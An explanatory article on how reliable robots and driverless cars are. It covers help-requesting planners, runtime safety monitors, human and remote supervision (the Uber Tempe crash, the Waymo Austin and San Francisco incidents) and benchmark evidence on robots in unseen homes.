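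KnowNo's developers calibrated it on 400 examples. They set the threshold slightly lower than the basic method requires, which lets more actions into the set, so that the guarantee would hold for 99 per cent of the calibration sets they might have drawn. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent, the robot reached a correct plan in 87 per cent of trials and asked for help in 67 per cent. Without help, it would have reached a correct plan in 62 per cent.

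However, the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because the calibration covered only the choice of plan. The guarantee that tasks will be completed applies only if the robot can physically carry out its plan, the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly and the person answers correctly. If the camera misidentifies an object, the guarantee can fail before the language model has scored anything.

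Frequent requests for help can also hide a weak model. When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5, which was biased towards some answer letters, the system still met its target for plans but asked for help in 86 per cent of cases. Such a robot is fairly safe but has little autonomy, because a person approves most of what it does.

CPNav, the home-searching robot, uses a model that interprets images to score each direction it could take. It discards directions that score below a threshold set from 500 simulated searches, and if none remain, it retraces its steps instead of asking for help. In two sets of 200 simulated searches, this raised the success rate from 81 to 86 per cent in one set and from 68.5 to 77 per cent in the other. In two real apartments, successes in 24 trials rose from 16 to 20, a difference that chance could easily produce.

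The guarantee for the real apartments was much weaker than these results. Chen and colleagues set α at 45 per cent, so they guaranteed only a 55 per cent chance that the robot would not discard a good route. They acknowledge that even that guarantee assumes simulated and real homes are exchangeable.

In one of their simulations, they set α at 30 per cent to guarantee a success rate of at least 70 per cent, given enough steps and a reachable target. When they narrowed the camera's view from 131 to 69 degrees and kept the old threshold, success fell to 40 per cent. A narrower view also gives the robot less information, so recalibration might not have restored the old rate, but it would have produced a valid guarantee.

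*ENCP* (2026) extends conformal prediction to robots that follow directions in ordinary language, and *INSIGHT* (2025) generates requests for help in robots that use a single network to turn images and instructions into movement. Obtaining calibration cases that resemble situations nobody has foreseen is much harder than finding enough computing power. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) runs its version on a small onboard computer that draws less than 30 watts.

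### A simple controller that can take over

*Runtime assurance* limits what complex software can do, so that safety depends less on recognising novelty. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*. A complex controller, which may contain neural networks, normally operates the machine, while a simpler, verified controller runs alongside it.

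The designers define a safe region of all states in which the machine is within its limits and has not hit anything. Inside it they mark a smaller *recovery region*, from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. When the machine reaches the edge of the recovery region, the simple controller takes over. The Boeing 777 similarly has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747.

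Rushby explains how a simple monitor can justify more confidence than testing alone. Suppose the complex controller creates a danger once in 10,000 hours, and engineers are 99 per cent confident that the monitor, which is small enough for them to check thoroughly, has no faults. Dangers then get past the monitor at an expected rate of at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one per million hours. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying the failure rates of two programs doesn't apply here, because the 1/100 is the engineers' remaining doubt about the monitor rather than a failure rate.

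The calculation assumes that the monitor receives good information. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that monitors, planners and recovery mechanisms may share sensors or clocks and so fail together. For example, if mud covers the only camera, even a perfect monitor that relies on that camera gives no protection.

Engineers can combine a monitor of this kind with a novelty alarm. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that sets the direction a spacecraft points. "AI watchdogs" examine activity inside the controller's neural network for signs that performance is about to degrade, while runtime assurance enforces hard limits on what the spacecraft does. The researchers consider pointing a safer first task than moving the spacecraft because its main risks,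 to solar power and communications, are manageable.

### Stopping within the distance a monitor can see

A car's stopping distance shows what such a monitor has to calculate. If the car travels at speed v, takes time t to begin braking and then slows at rate a, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², a vehicle travels 15 metres before the brakes act and 75 metres afterwards, a total of 90 metres. If the monitor can detect only 60 metres of clear road, it has to allow for an obstacle just beyond that. To stop within 60 metres, the vehicle can travel at no more than 24 metres per second (86 km/h). Fog lowers this limit further by shortening the distance the monitor can detect.

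A Simplex monitor would let the driving software continue until an obstacle was 90 metres away and then brake fully. A *control barrier function* intervenes earlier and more gently. Let h be the margin, meaning the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. The car is safe as long as h is not negative, and the monitor permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. If γ is 0.5 per second, a margin of 60 metres may shrink by at most 30 metres per second, a margin of 20 metres by at most 10, and a margin of zero not at all. A car approaching a stationary lorry at 30 metres per second can therefore hold its speed until the lorry is 150 metres away, and must then begin to slow down. Of the commands that satisfy the rule, the monitor selects the one closest to what the driving software requested.

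Both methods come with a mathematical proof that the car will not hit the obstacle, but the proof is about the car and road in the equations. The real stopping distance may be longer:

| Conditions at 30 metres per second | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|
| As the monitor assumes | 90 m |
| The brakes take 1 second to respond | 105 m |
| Snow halves the braking to 3 m/s² | 165 m |
| The obstacle is an oncoming car that brakes equally hard | 180 m |

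If the monitor assumes a dry road but the road is covered in snow, the car starts braking 90 metres from the lorry and hits it at 21 metres per second (76 km/h). *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) says more generally that such guarantees weaken when information about the machine's state is out of date or the model of its motion is wrong.

### What the monitor has to recognise

The equations also assume that the monitor has the obstacle's correct position. An aircraft's instruments measure height and speed directly, but a car has to detect obstacles using camera images or *lidar*, which measures distance with laser pulses.

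Rushby thinks a monitor could do this with simpler software than the car needs for driving, because it only has to detect that something is in the way. One of his examples is the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in March 2018. US investigators found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her. A monitor that ignored classification might well have stopped the car in time, but Rushby's "surely" is too strong without a test of how often it would also have stopped the car unnecessarily.

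Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a car cannot be at once simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to prevent collisions and tolerant enough to avoid needless braking. In a snowstorm, for example, lidar pulses bounce off the flakes. If the monitor counts every reflection as an obstacle, it brakes on an empty road. A crude filter that removes the snow may also remove a motorcycle, and a filter good enough to distinguish the two is likely to be too complex to verify.

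Their solution is to have the complex software find the evidence and the monitor check it. The software submits a set of lidar readings, which the sensor has digitally signed to prevent forgery. Each reading shows that a pulse travelled freely to some point ahead, and the monitor only has to check that there are enough readings, spaced closely enough, to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. They built a version on a race car for a model of the problem and formally verified the monitor. The monitor still depends on the sensor, and it cannot rule out someone stepping into a clear path.

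Bloomfield and Rushby instead suggest several layers of protection. Automatic emergency braking can be simple and well verified if its job is narrow, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph, but it brakes harshly and may cause a rear-end crash. They would therefore put another learned system between the emergency brake and the main software. If the main software classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, this middle layer might treat the object as a possible hazard and change lanes early, before the emergency brake has to act. Engineers couldn't fully verify the middle layer, but it only has to make emergency braking rarer.

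Some dangers look identical to safe conditions, however good the perception is. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal study of justified reliance on AI, proves that any guard that acts on observations is sound only if every action it accepts is acceptable in every possible world that would produce the same observation. Suppose water 5 centimetres deep looks the same to a car as water 50 centimetres deep. If the designers include both depths among the possible worlds, the guard must stop the car at every puddle that looks like this until it has better information. If they leave out the deep water, the guard lets the car drive into it, even though the proof of soundness remains correct for the worlds they listed.

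### When stopping is not safe

A monitor also needs a safe action to switch to, and that action depends on the machine. For a slow delivery robot on a pavement, stopping usually works. A car that stops in a live motorway lane becomes an obstacle for every driver behind it. It may be safer to continue slowly to the next exit, provided the fault hasn't affected steering or vision. A humanoid robot may fall if it cuts power to its legs. Many industrial plants have a separate system that shuts the process down in a fixed order.

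Engineers distinguish *fail-stop* systems, which switch off when something goes wrong, from *fail-operational* ones, which keep working, though perhaps less well. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, but many autopilots are fail-stop because designers have assumed that the pilots can take over.

In 2009 that assumption failed on Air France flight 447. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. According to Breaking Defense, a defence news site, the sudden handover startled the crew and the alarms confused them. The junior pilot kept pulling back on the stick, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard.

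Rushby objects that automation of this kind "gives up when things get difficult" and, without warning, leaves the pilot with the hardest part of the flight. Human pilots hand over control formally, by saying "your airplane" and "my airplane", and he wants automation to do the same and then keep helping. His argument would hold even if pilots took over fairly well, because a lone pilot may be busy with another emergency.

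In his study with Alves and colleagues, he explains what "never give up" could have meant on flight 447. The recommended procedure without airspeed data is to hold pitch and engine thrust constant. Software could have done that, and perhaps improved on it by using the last good airspeed readings and the current speed over the ground. The software would also change its goal from completing the flight to landing as soon as possible, and air traffic controllers would treat the aircraft as if a pilot had declared an emergency.

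Nobody could certify this as safe, since at that altitude the aircraft has little margin between flying too slowly and too fast. Alves and colleagues therefore propose lower certification requirements for such emergencies. The risks they see are that manufacturers will use the exception to avoid difficult certification work and that the emergency mode will switch on when nothing is wrong. Both are serious, but to be worth having, the emergency mode only has to be safer than disconnecting, not as safe as normal flight.

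### Full authority for one task

Some aircraft already give automation full control in an emergency, for one well-defined task. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014, continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If almost no time is left to avoid the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre without the pilot's approval and then returns control. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out during a hard turn over Arizona.

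Auto GCAS is close to a Simplex design in which the complex controller is a human. It intervenes only at nearly the last moment because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would not tolerate frequent interruptions. Its terrain map doesn't show other aircraft, so it doesn't prevent mid-air collisions.

Garmin Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020, can take over a light aircraft in an emergency and land it. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engine. In December 2025 it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The two pilots aboard were conscious but left the system in control.

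Full authority is easier to justify here than in a taxi because the task is narrow and the alternative is often a fatal crash. Neither system could have rescued United flight 232, which had lost its hydraulic controls. But both can respond to emergencies with causes their designers never considered, because they don't have to identify the cause. A diving F-16 needs the same manoeuvre whether its pilot has fainted, become disoriented or stared too long at a target.

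Car designers can use the same approach for dangers that can be detected from a few measurements, such as distance and closing speed. It is much less useful for the failures that Waymo has had trouble fixing. A car that passes a stopped school bus, or drives between cones into an empty closed lane, may have 200 metres of clear road ahead, so a monitor that checks only stopping distance would let it continue.

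## Can a human supervisor cover the situations the machine cannot handle?

Most people would recognise a stopped school bus or a row of cones that a simple stopping-distance monitor ignores. Companies therefore often keep a person in reserve, in the driving seat or in a distant control room. This person can help only if they learn of the problem in time and respond correctly.

### The ironies of automation

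*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how engineers who automate an industrial plant automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the ones they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to handle the hardest cases without the routine work that used to keep their skills fresh.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments. Someone out of practice tends to overshoot, so the output swings around its target, and they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the adjustment. They also lack a sense of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. An operator who takes over from a failing automatic system doesn't have that time, and the pilots of Air France flight 447 didn't either.

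Practice helps, and Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift or regular sessions in a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. Systems that rarely need a person may therefore need the most spending on training. For failures that develop within seconds, she thinks only an automatic response will work, and that engineers should not build the plant if they can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable.

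### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two ways of relying on automation badly. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, for example by not checking a system that needs it. *Disuse* is neglecting or switching off automation that would have helped. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

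John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that designers should aim for *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability, rather than as much trust as possible. Trust should also vary with the situation, because a supervisor who judged a Waymo by its overall crash record would trust it too much near a stopped school bus.

Good performance makes calibration harder because it gives the supervisor little to do and few failures to learn from. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 95 per cent of them, so one gets through every 20,000 miles. The manufacturer then improves the software so that it makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only half. One mistake still gets through every 20,000 miles, so the car is no safer than before.

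These figures are invented, but experiments support the direction of the effect. In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people carry out two tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored for engine faults. Participants caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low.

### Vigilance and takeover time

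Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments are the classic evidence on vigilance. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in small, regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, after which performance changed little. Bainbridge cites Mackworth when she claims that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. His results don't support so strong a claim, since the volunteers still caught most of the double steps, but a driver who missed a quarter of a car's dangerous mistakes would be a poor safeguard.

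Takeover experiments usually study an easier problem, in which the car recognises that it needs help and sounds an alert. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph, with no emergency. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds to resume control (about 140 metres of travel), or 6.1 seconds when reading (190 metres). The slowest response took almost 26 seconds (800 metres). A Level 3 car that keeps driving for ten seconds after its request would give the median driver enough time, but not the slowest.

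A driver can resume control quickly and still drive badly, for example by grabbing the wheel within two seconds and steering into the next lane without looking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, therefore separates takeover time from the *time budget*, which is the time available, and from the outcome.

Drivers on real roads probably take over more slowly than laboratory times suggest. When Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019, they found that people took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly if they were holding a device or doing something else that required looking away from the road. A driver who hasn't had to take over in six months has had no recent practice and is more likely to be holding a phone.

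### The operator in the Uber test car

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a trained operator in the driver's seat. In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what she and the software did.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, to allow for false alarms and give the operator a chance to take over. They had also programmed it not to brake hard if that would make the crash less severe but not prevent it. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the Volvo system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact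 speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was therefore the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

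She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The company had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the video. The checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules. The crash doesn't show how well a conscientious operator would have done, but those 18 cases suggest that her behaviour was not a freak event.

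When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second operator and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away from the road for several seconds, and later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. These measures allow for lapses in attention, which is more realistic than relying on instructions to concentrate.

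### Cars that ask questions

A driverless taxi can request *remote assistance* by sending a question and its camera images to a person in a control room. The car still controls its own steering and brakes. Household robots that ask which bowl to use work in a similar way, but the car may be in traffic while it waits for an answer.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's assistants do not continuously watch any car. They answer requests from the cars, then return to a general pool. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo adds that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone replies. This avoids much of the vigilance problem, because assistants handle one request after another instead of waiting for a rare failure. But they can't help when a car makes a mistake without detecting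 any uncertainty, because nothing prompts it to send a request.

Some companies also allow limited remote driving. Tesla's letter to Markey says its staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo says its specialists can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though as of February 2026 they had done this only in training.

Remote help works well when there is no hurry. After a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The assistant could not have prevented the collision, because the car had to brake long before anyone in a control room could have understood the scene.

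Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's staffing does set an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. In February 2026, it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, or roughly 700,000 minutes of staff time a week, and its cars drove over four million miles a week. The assistants therefore spent at most about one minute helping for every six miles driven. The true figure must be lower, since they also have idle time and other duties.

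### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after Waymo finished its school-bus update, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed it, four of them before the assistant answered. Nobody was hurt. These findings, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

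Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. It asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines on local licences, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo's usual transmission delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the error either, because the bus was stopped long enough for four other vehicles to pass.

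A car that can reject a human assistant's advice is protected from some of the assistant's mistakes but not others. If the assistant suggests a path and a cyclist enters it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But when the car asks whether a bus has active signals, it does so because its own detection is uncertain, so it has little basis for overruling the answer.

The car could still require more evidence before moving than before staying put. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

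(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8 per cent

That is still far too high for a car to drive past children. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent if the two assistants made mistakes independently, though they might both misread the same poor image. Waiting for a second answer delays other drivers by a few seconds, which seems worthwhile for this question but would be excessive for checking whether a passenger has left a bag behind.

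### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation from a human assistant. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a sudden rise in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

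A company that staffs for average demand can have too few human assistants when many cars need help at once. If 1,000 cars each need help once an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute, the company needs an average of about 17 assistants (1,000/60). If all 1,000 requests arrive within the same five minutes, it needs 200 assistants (1,000/5) to handle them in that time.

The table shows the average wait before an assistant becomes free. The middle column uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes questions arrive at random and answers vary in length but average one minute. The last column assumes the 1,000 questions arrive evenly over the five minutes and each take one minute to answer.

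| Assistants on duty | Average wait in an ordinary hour | Average wait if every car asks within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 20 | 6 seconds | 22 minutes |
| 25 | Under 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 200 | None | None |

A few extra assistants are enough to handle ordinary variation in demand, because the cars' requests for help are mostly unrelated. They make little difference when one event causes every car to need help at once. A company with 25 assistants could have excellent response times for years and discover the problem only in its first large power cut. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked during smaller outages.

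More staff might not have been enough in San Francisco. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, so it increased the demand for help while weakening the connection used to provide it. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants handling each car separately might have had trouble clearing such a jam, because some cars had to move before others could.

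Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This distinction helps in finding the cause, but the two are hard to separate when the software responds to uncertainty by asking a person for help. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators need to oversee how companies use remote assistance.

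Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This gives the cars more autonomy and reduces the load on assistants. The change is sensible if the assistants were nearly always confirming what the cars would have done anyway, but Waymo has not published how often they disagreed. During the same power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car that treats the dark signal as a four-way stop may do the wrong thing.

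A company can also reduce the number of cars before the queue grows. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. For cars already on the road, the best protection is a safe way to wait. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This helps whether the control room is overloaded or the phone network has failed, as long as hundreds of vehicles don't need to stop in the same place.

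### When supervision only moves responsibility

The NTSB named the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the death in Tempe and listed Uber's poor oversight and safety culture among the contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the investigators mainly blamed the operator even though they recognised that routine trips inevitably erode vigilance.

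The operator broke a clear rule against using her phone, so she deserves some blame. But Green's objection is right about safeguard design. The NTSB itself concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. A company that knows this and still relies on one person to watch for a rare failure, with a second or two to react, is mostly shifting the blame to that person.

Supervision adds more safety when the machine can detect that it needs help and wait safely for it, and when the person can find out something the machine can't. All of these conditions hold when a remote assistant helps a parked car find a way round a fallen tree. The Austin arrangement was reasonable because the car was stationary and the assistant had a simple question to answer, but it depended on the assistant answering correctly.

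Companies can measure how often remote assistants give wrong answers. Bainbridge warns against making a machine fail on purpose to keep its supervisor alert, because the supervisor will stop trusting it. With remote assistance, a company can run a gentler test by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the live questions. Waymo told Markey that it already checks whether its assistants' answers are correct. If it published the error rate for questions about school buses, outsiders could estimate how many buses its cars will pass on bad advice. For example, if assistants wrongly answered "No" to one question in 1,000, cars that sent questions about 20,000 loading buses a year would pass about 20 of them.

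## How reliable are robots in places they have not seen?

A driverless taxi company can map a city before carrying passengers there, but a household robot has to work in kitchens its engineers have never visited. The large majority of industrial robots in use avoid this problem because they follow scripts or have a person steering them, according to a 2026 review of robot abilities by Epoch AI, a research institute. A scripted arm can weld the same seam thousands of times a day, but if someone moves the car body ten centimetres, it welds in the wrong place.

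### From camera images to movements

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually start with a model that has learned from web data how pictures relate to text. They then train it on recordings of people steering robots through tasks, so that it gives a high probability to the movements those people made.

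Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. If a user tells its robot to clean the bedroom, the system works as follows:

1. The model receives the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction.
2. It produces a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the pillow".
3. From that description and the images, it produces 50 sets of targets for the arms, grippers, body and wheels, which cover the next second.
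4. Simple motor controllers carry out these movements, and the model then works from new images.

Nobody has to program the positions of objects such as pillows into the model. Black and colleagues expected it to cope with new homes because its training data was varied. In the first stage of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as web images and robots fixed to tables. The other 2.4 per cent came from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes.

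There is some evidence that the web data help mainly with unfamiliar objects, as expected. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports that removing the data lowered the success rate with unfamiliar types of object from 94 to 74 per cent, but with familiar types only from 83 to 82. The 94 and 83 per cent aren't directly comparable, because the robot only had to put the unfamiliar objects in a drawer, while the test with familiar ones also included putting dishes in the sink.

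### Homes that were not in the training data

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were absent from its training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task. They report that it succeeded consistently, but their scores give partial credit. In the dish task, the robot earned one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink, so it could score 50 per cent without putting any dish in the sink.

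The results also exclude trials cancelled because of robot faults, lack of time or other causes. This is reasonable when comparing two models, but an owner would count a breakdown as a failure. The robot's remaining mistakes included struggling with unfamiliar drawer handles, blocking its own view of a spill with its arm, and sometimes opening and closing the same drawer repeatedly.

In a separate experiment, Black and colleagues varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104. The model trained on 104 places did about as well in unfamiliar mock homes as one that had trained in those homes. Training in many different places can therefore make up for not having seen a particular home, at least for tidying tasks like these.

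In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested a successor on 14 scenarios in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms. They gave the robot three to six instructions in each scenario and measured the share it followed correctly. Across all their experiments, success rates were often above 90 per cent for tasks in the training data, but between 60 and 80 per cent for tasks new to the model or to that type of robot.

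One of those new combinations was folding shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which the model had no laundry data. The model succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, about the same as ten expert operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. So some of the failures probably reflect the difficulty of the task or the arms rather than a weakness specific to the model.

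Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't be certain which tasks are unseen, because their dataset contains so many scenes and behaviours. A company that doesn't know what its robot has practised will find it hard to list the situations that are new to the robot.

Sunday, which makes the household robot Memo, has published a clear example of a robot's good record not carrying over to places it had not seen. The company trained versions of its laundry-folding model on different amounts of general data and ran 50 trials for each figure below.

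| Share of the general data used | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12 per cent | 100% | 90% |
| 25 per cent | 100% | 92% |
| 50 per cent | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The five versions perform almost equally in familiar conditions, but one of them fails six times out of seven elsewhere, which a customer who saw only the column for familiar conditions would miss. By the rule of three, the 50 trials without a failure in the last row show only that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent.

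Humanoid.guide reports Sunday's claim that, in a larger test in July 2026, its Memo robot folded laundry in unseen homes with 99.1 per cent success. The company made no adjustments between homes and counted 778 successful folds across nine types of garment, which implies about seven failures in 785 attempts. This is impressive for unfamiliar places, but the result comes from the manufacturer and covers one task.

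Walking robots given a wider range of tasks do much worse. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve models that control humanoid robots. The model that did best on unseen tasks succeeded 25.2 per cent of the time, down from 80.2 per cent on tasks it had trained on. In unseen scenes, no model averaged more than 15.5 per cent. One model beat another on familiar tasks but did worse on unfamiliar ones, so a buyer who compared the two on familiar tasks would have chosen the wrong one for unfamiliar tasks.

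The training method also matters. *SimVLA* (2026) describes 2,120 real trials in a mock kitchen, a pantry and a home. A model trained in many varied simulated kitchens kept most of its performance in the new places, while a fine-tuned model lost much of its performance. Together with Sunday's figures, this suggests that a robot can become reliable in new homes when its makers limit the task and vary nearly everything else in training. There is much less evidence that a robot can be reliable there at whatever task its owner requests.

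### Changing one thing at a time

When a robot fails in a new home, the light, the furniture and the objects have all changed at once, so it is hard to identify the cause. Simulated tests can change each one separately. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, is now too easy to distinguish between the best models. The model in *NF-VLA* (2026), for example, completed 1,967 of 2,000 attempts. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) keeps the same tasks but alters their conditions in seven ways. The table shows its results for OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeds about 97 per cent of the time on the original tasks. The number of variants comes from *DIVA* (2026).

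| What changes | Variants | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 1,076 | 93% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 89% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 80% |
| Sensor noise | 1,601 | 76% |
| Layout of objects | 1,525 | 74% |
| Camera position or angle | 1,599 | 56% |
| Robot's starting position | 1,550 | 32% |
| All variants | 10,030 | 70% |

A person would barely notice some of these changes. The model had apparently learned movements that work only from one starting position and one camera angle, so an installer could ruin its performance by mounting the camera differently.

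Other models have different weaknesses. The success rate of the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) falls by only half a percentage point when its images are noisy, but it is 9.8 per cent when the camera is moved. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96 per cent success from new starting positions, where OpenVLA-OFT was weakest, but 61 per cent with a moved camera and 58 per cent with a new layout.

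*ΔWAM* also gives an overall score of 87.8 per cent. Combining its results by category with the numbers of variants in the table gives at most about 83 per cent, so at least one of the paper's figures needs checking. Even a correct overall score would be a poor guide to how a robot will perform in a new home, because the score depends on how many variants of each kind the test contains. A robot that performs poorly when the camera angle changes might do well in a hundred homes but fail constantly in one where it has to work from a lower table.

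A 2025 paper on LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of the original tests, reported that models scoring above 90 per cent on the originals could fall to zero, which suggests that they had largely memorised the original tests. Only a year later, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reported 95.2 per cent for AMP1, which attempts each task once, without demonstrations or practice. AMP1 hasn't trained on the tests, so memorising their movements can't explain its score. However, the objects are simulated and may slip, bend or break differently from real ones.

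*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven academic institutions who compared seven models on real robots in more than 600 paired trials. The evaluators could choose their own tasks and rooms, so developers could not tune a model to them in advance. Atreya and colleagues found that this approach ranked the models more accurately than conventional testing at one site. But a ranking doesn't give a failure rate, and the best of the seven models may still fail too often to work unsupervised in a kitchen.

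### What twenty trials can show

Trials on real robots are slow because someone usually has to put the objects back after each one. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports more than 800 trials of seven models, which took over 20 hours of running time, not counting resets. Even that many trials allowed only one run of each model on each variant of a task.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. The Clopper–Pearson method, an exact method like the one Waymo uses for crash counts, gives a 95 per cent interval for the success rate of 68 to 99 per cent. The robot might therefore fail anywhere from about once in three attempts to once in eighty.

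If a second robot succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, that would be weak evidence that it is worse than the first. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 24 per cent of the time.

The table applies the same method to other results. NVIDIA calculated the rows for 70 and 1,030 trials. It also says that most published robot tests are too small to show which of two models is better.

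| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48–100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| 31 of 35 | 89% | 73–97% |
| 63 of 70 | 90% | 80.5–95.9% |
| 927 of 1,030 | 90% | 88.0–91.8% |
| 778 of 785 | 99.1% | 98.2–99.6% |

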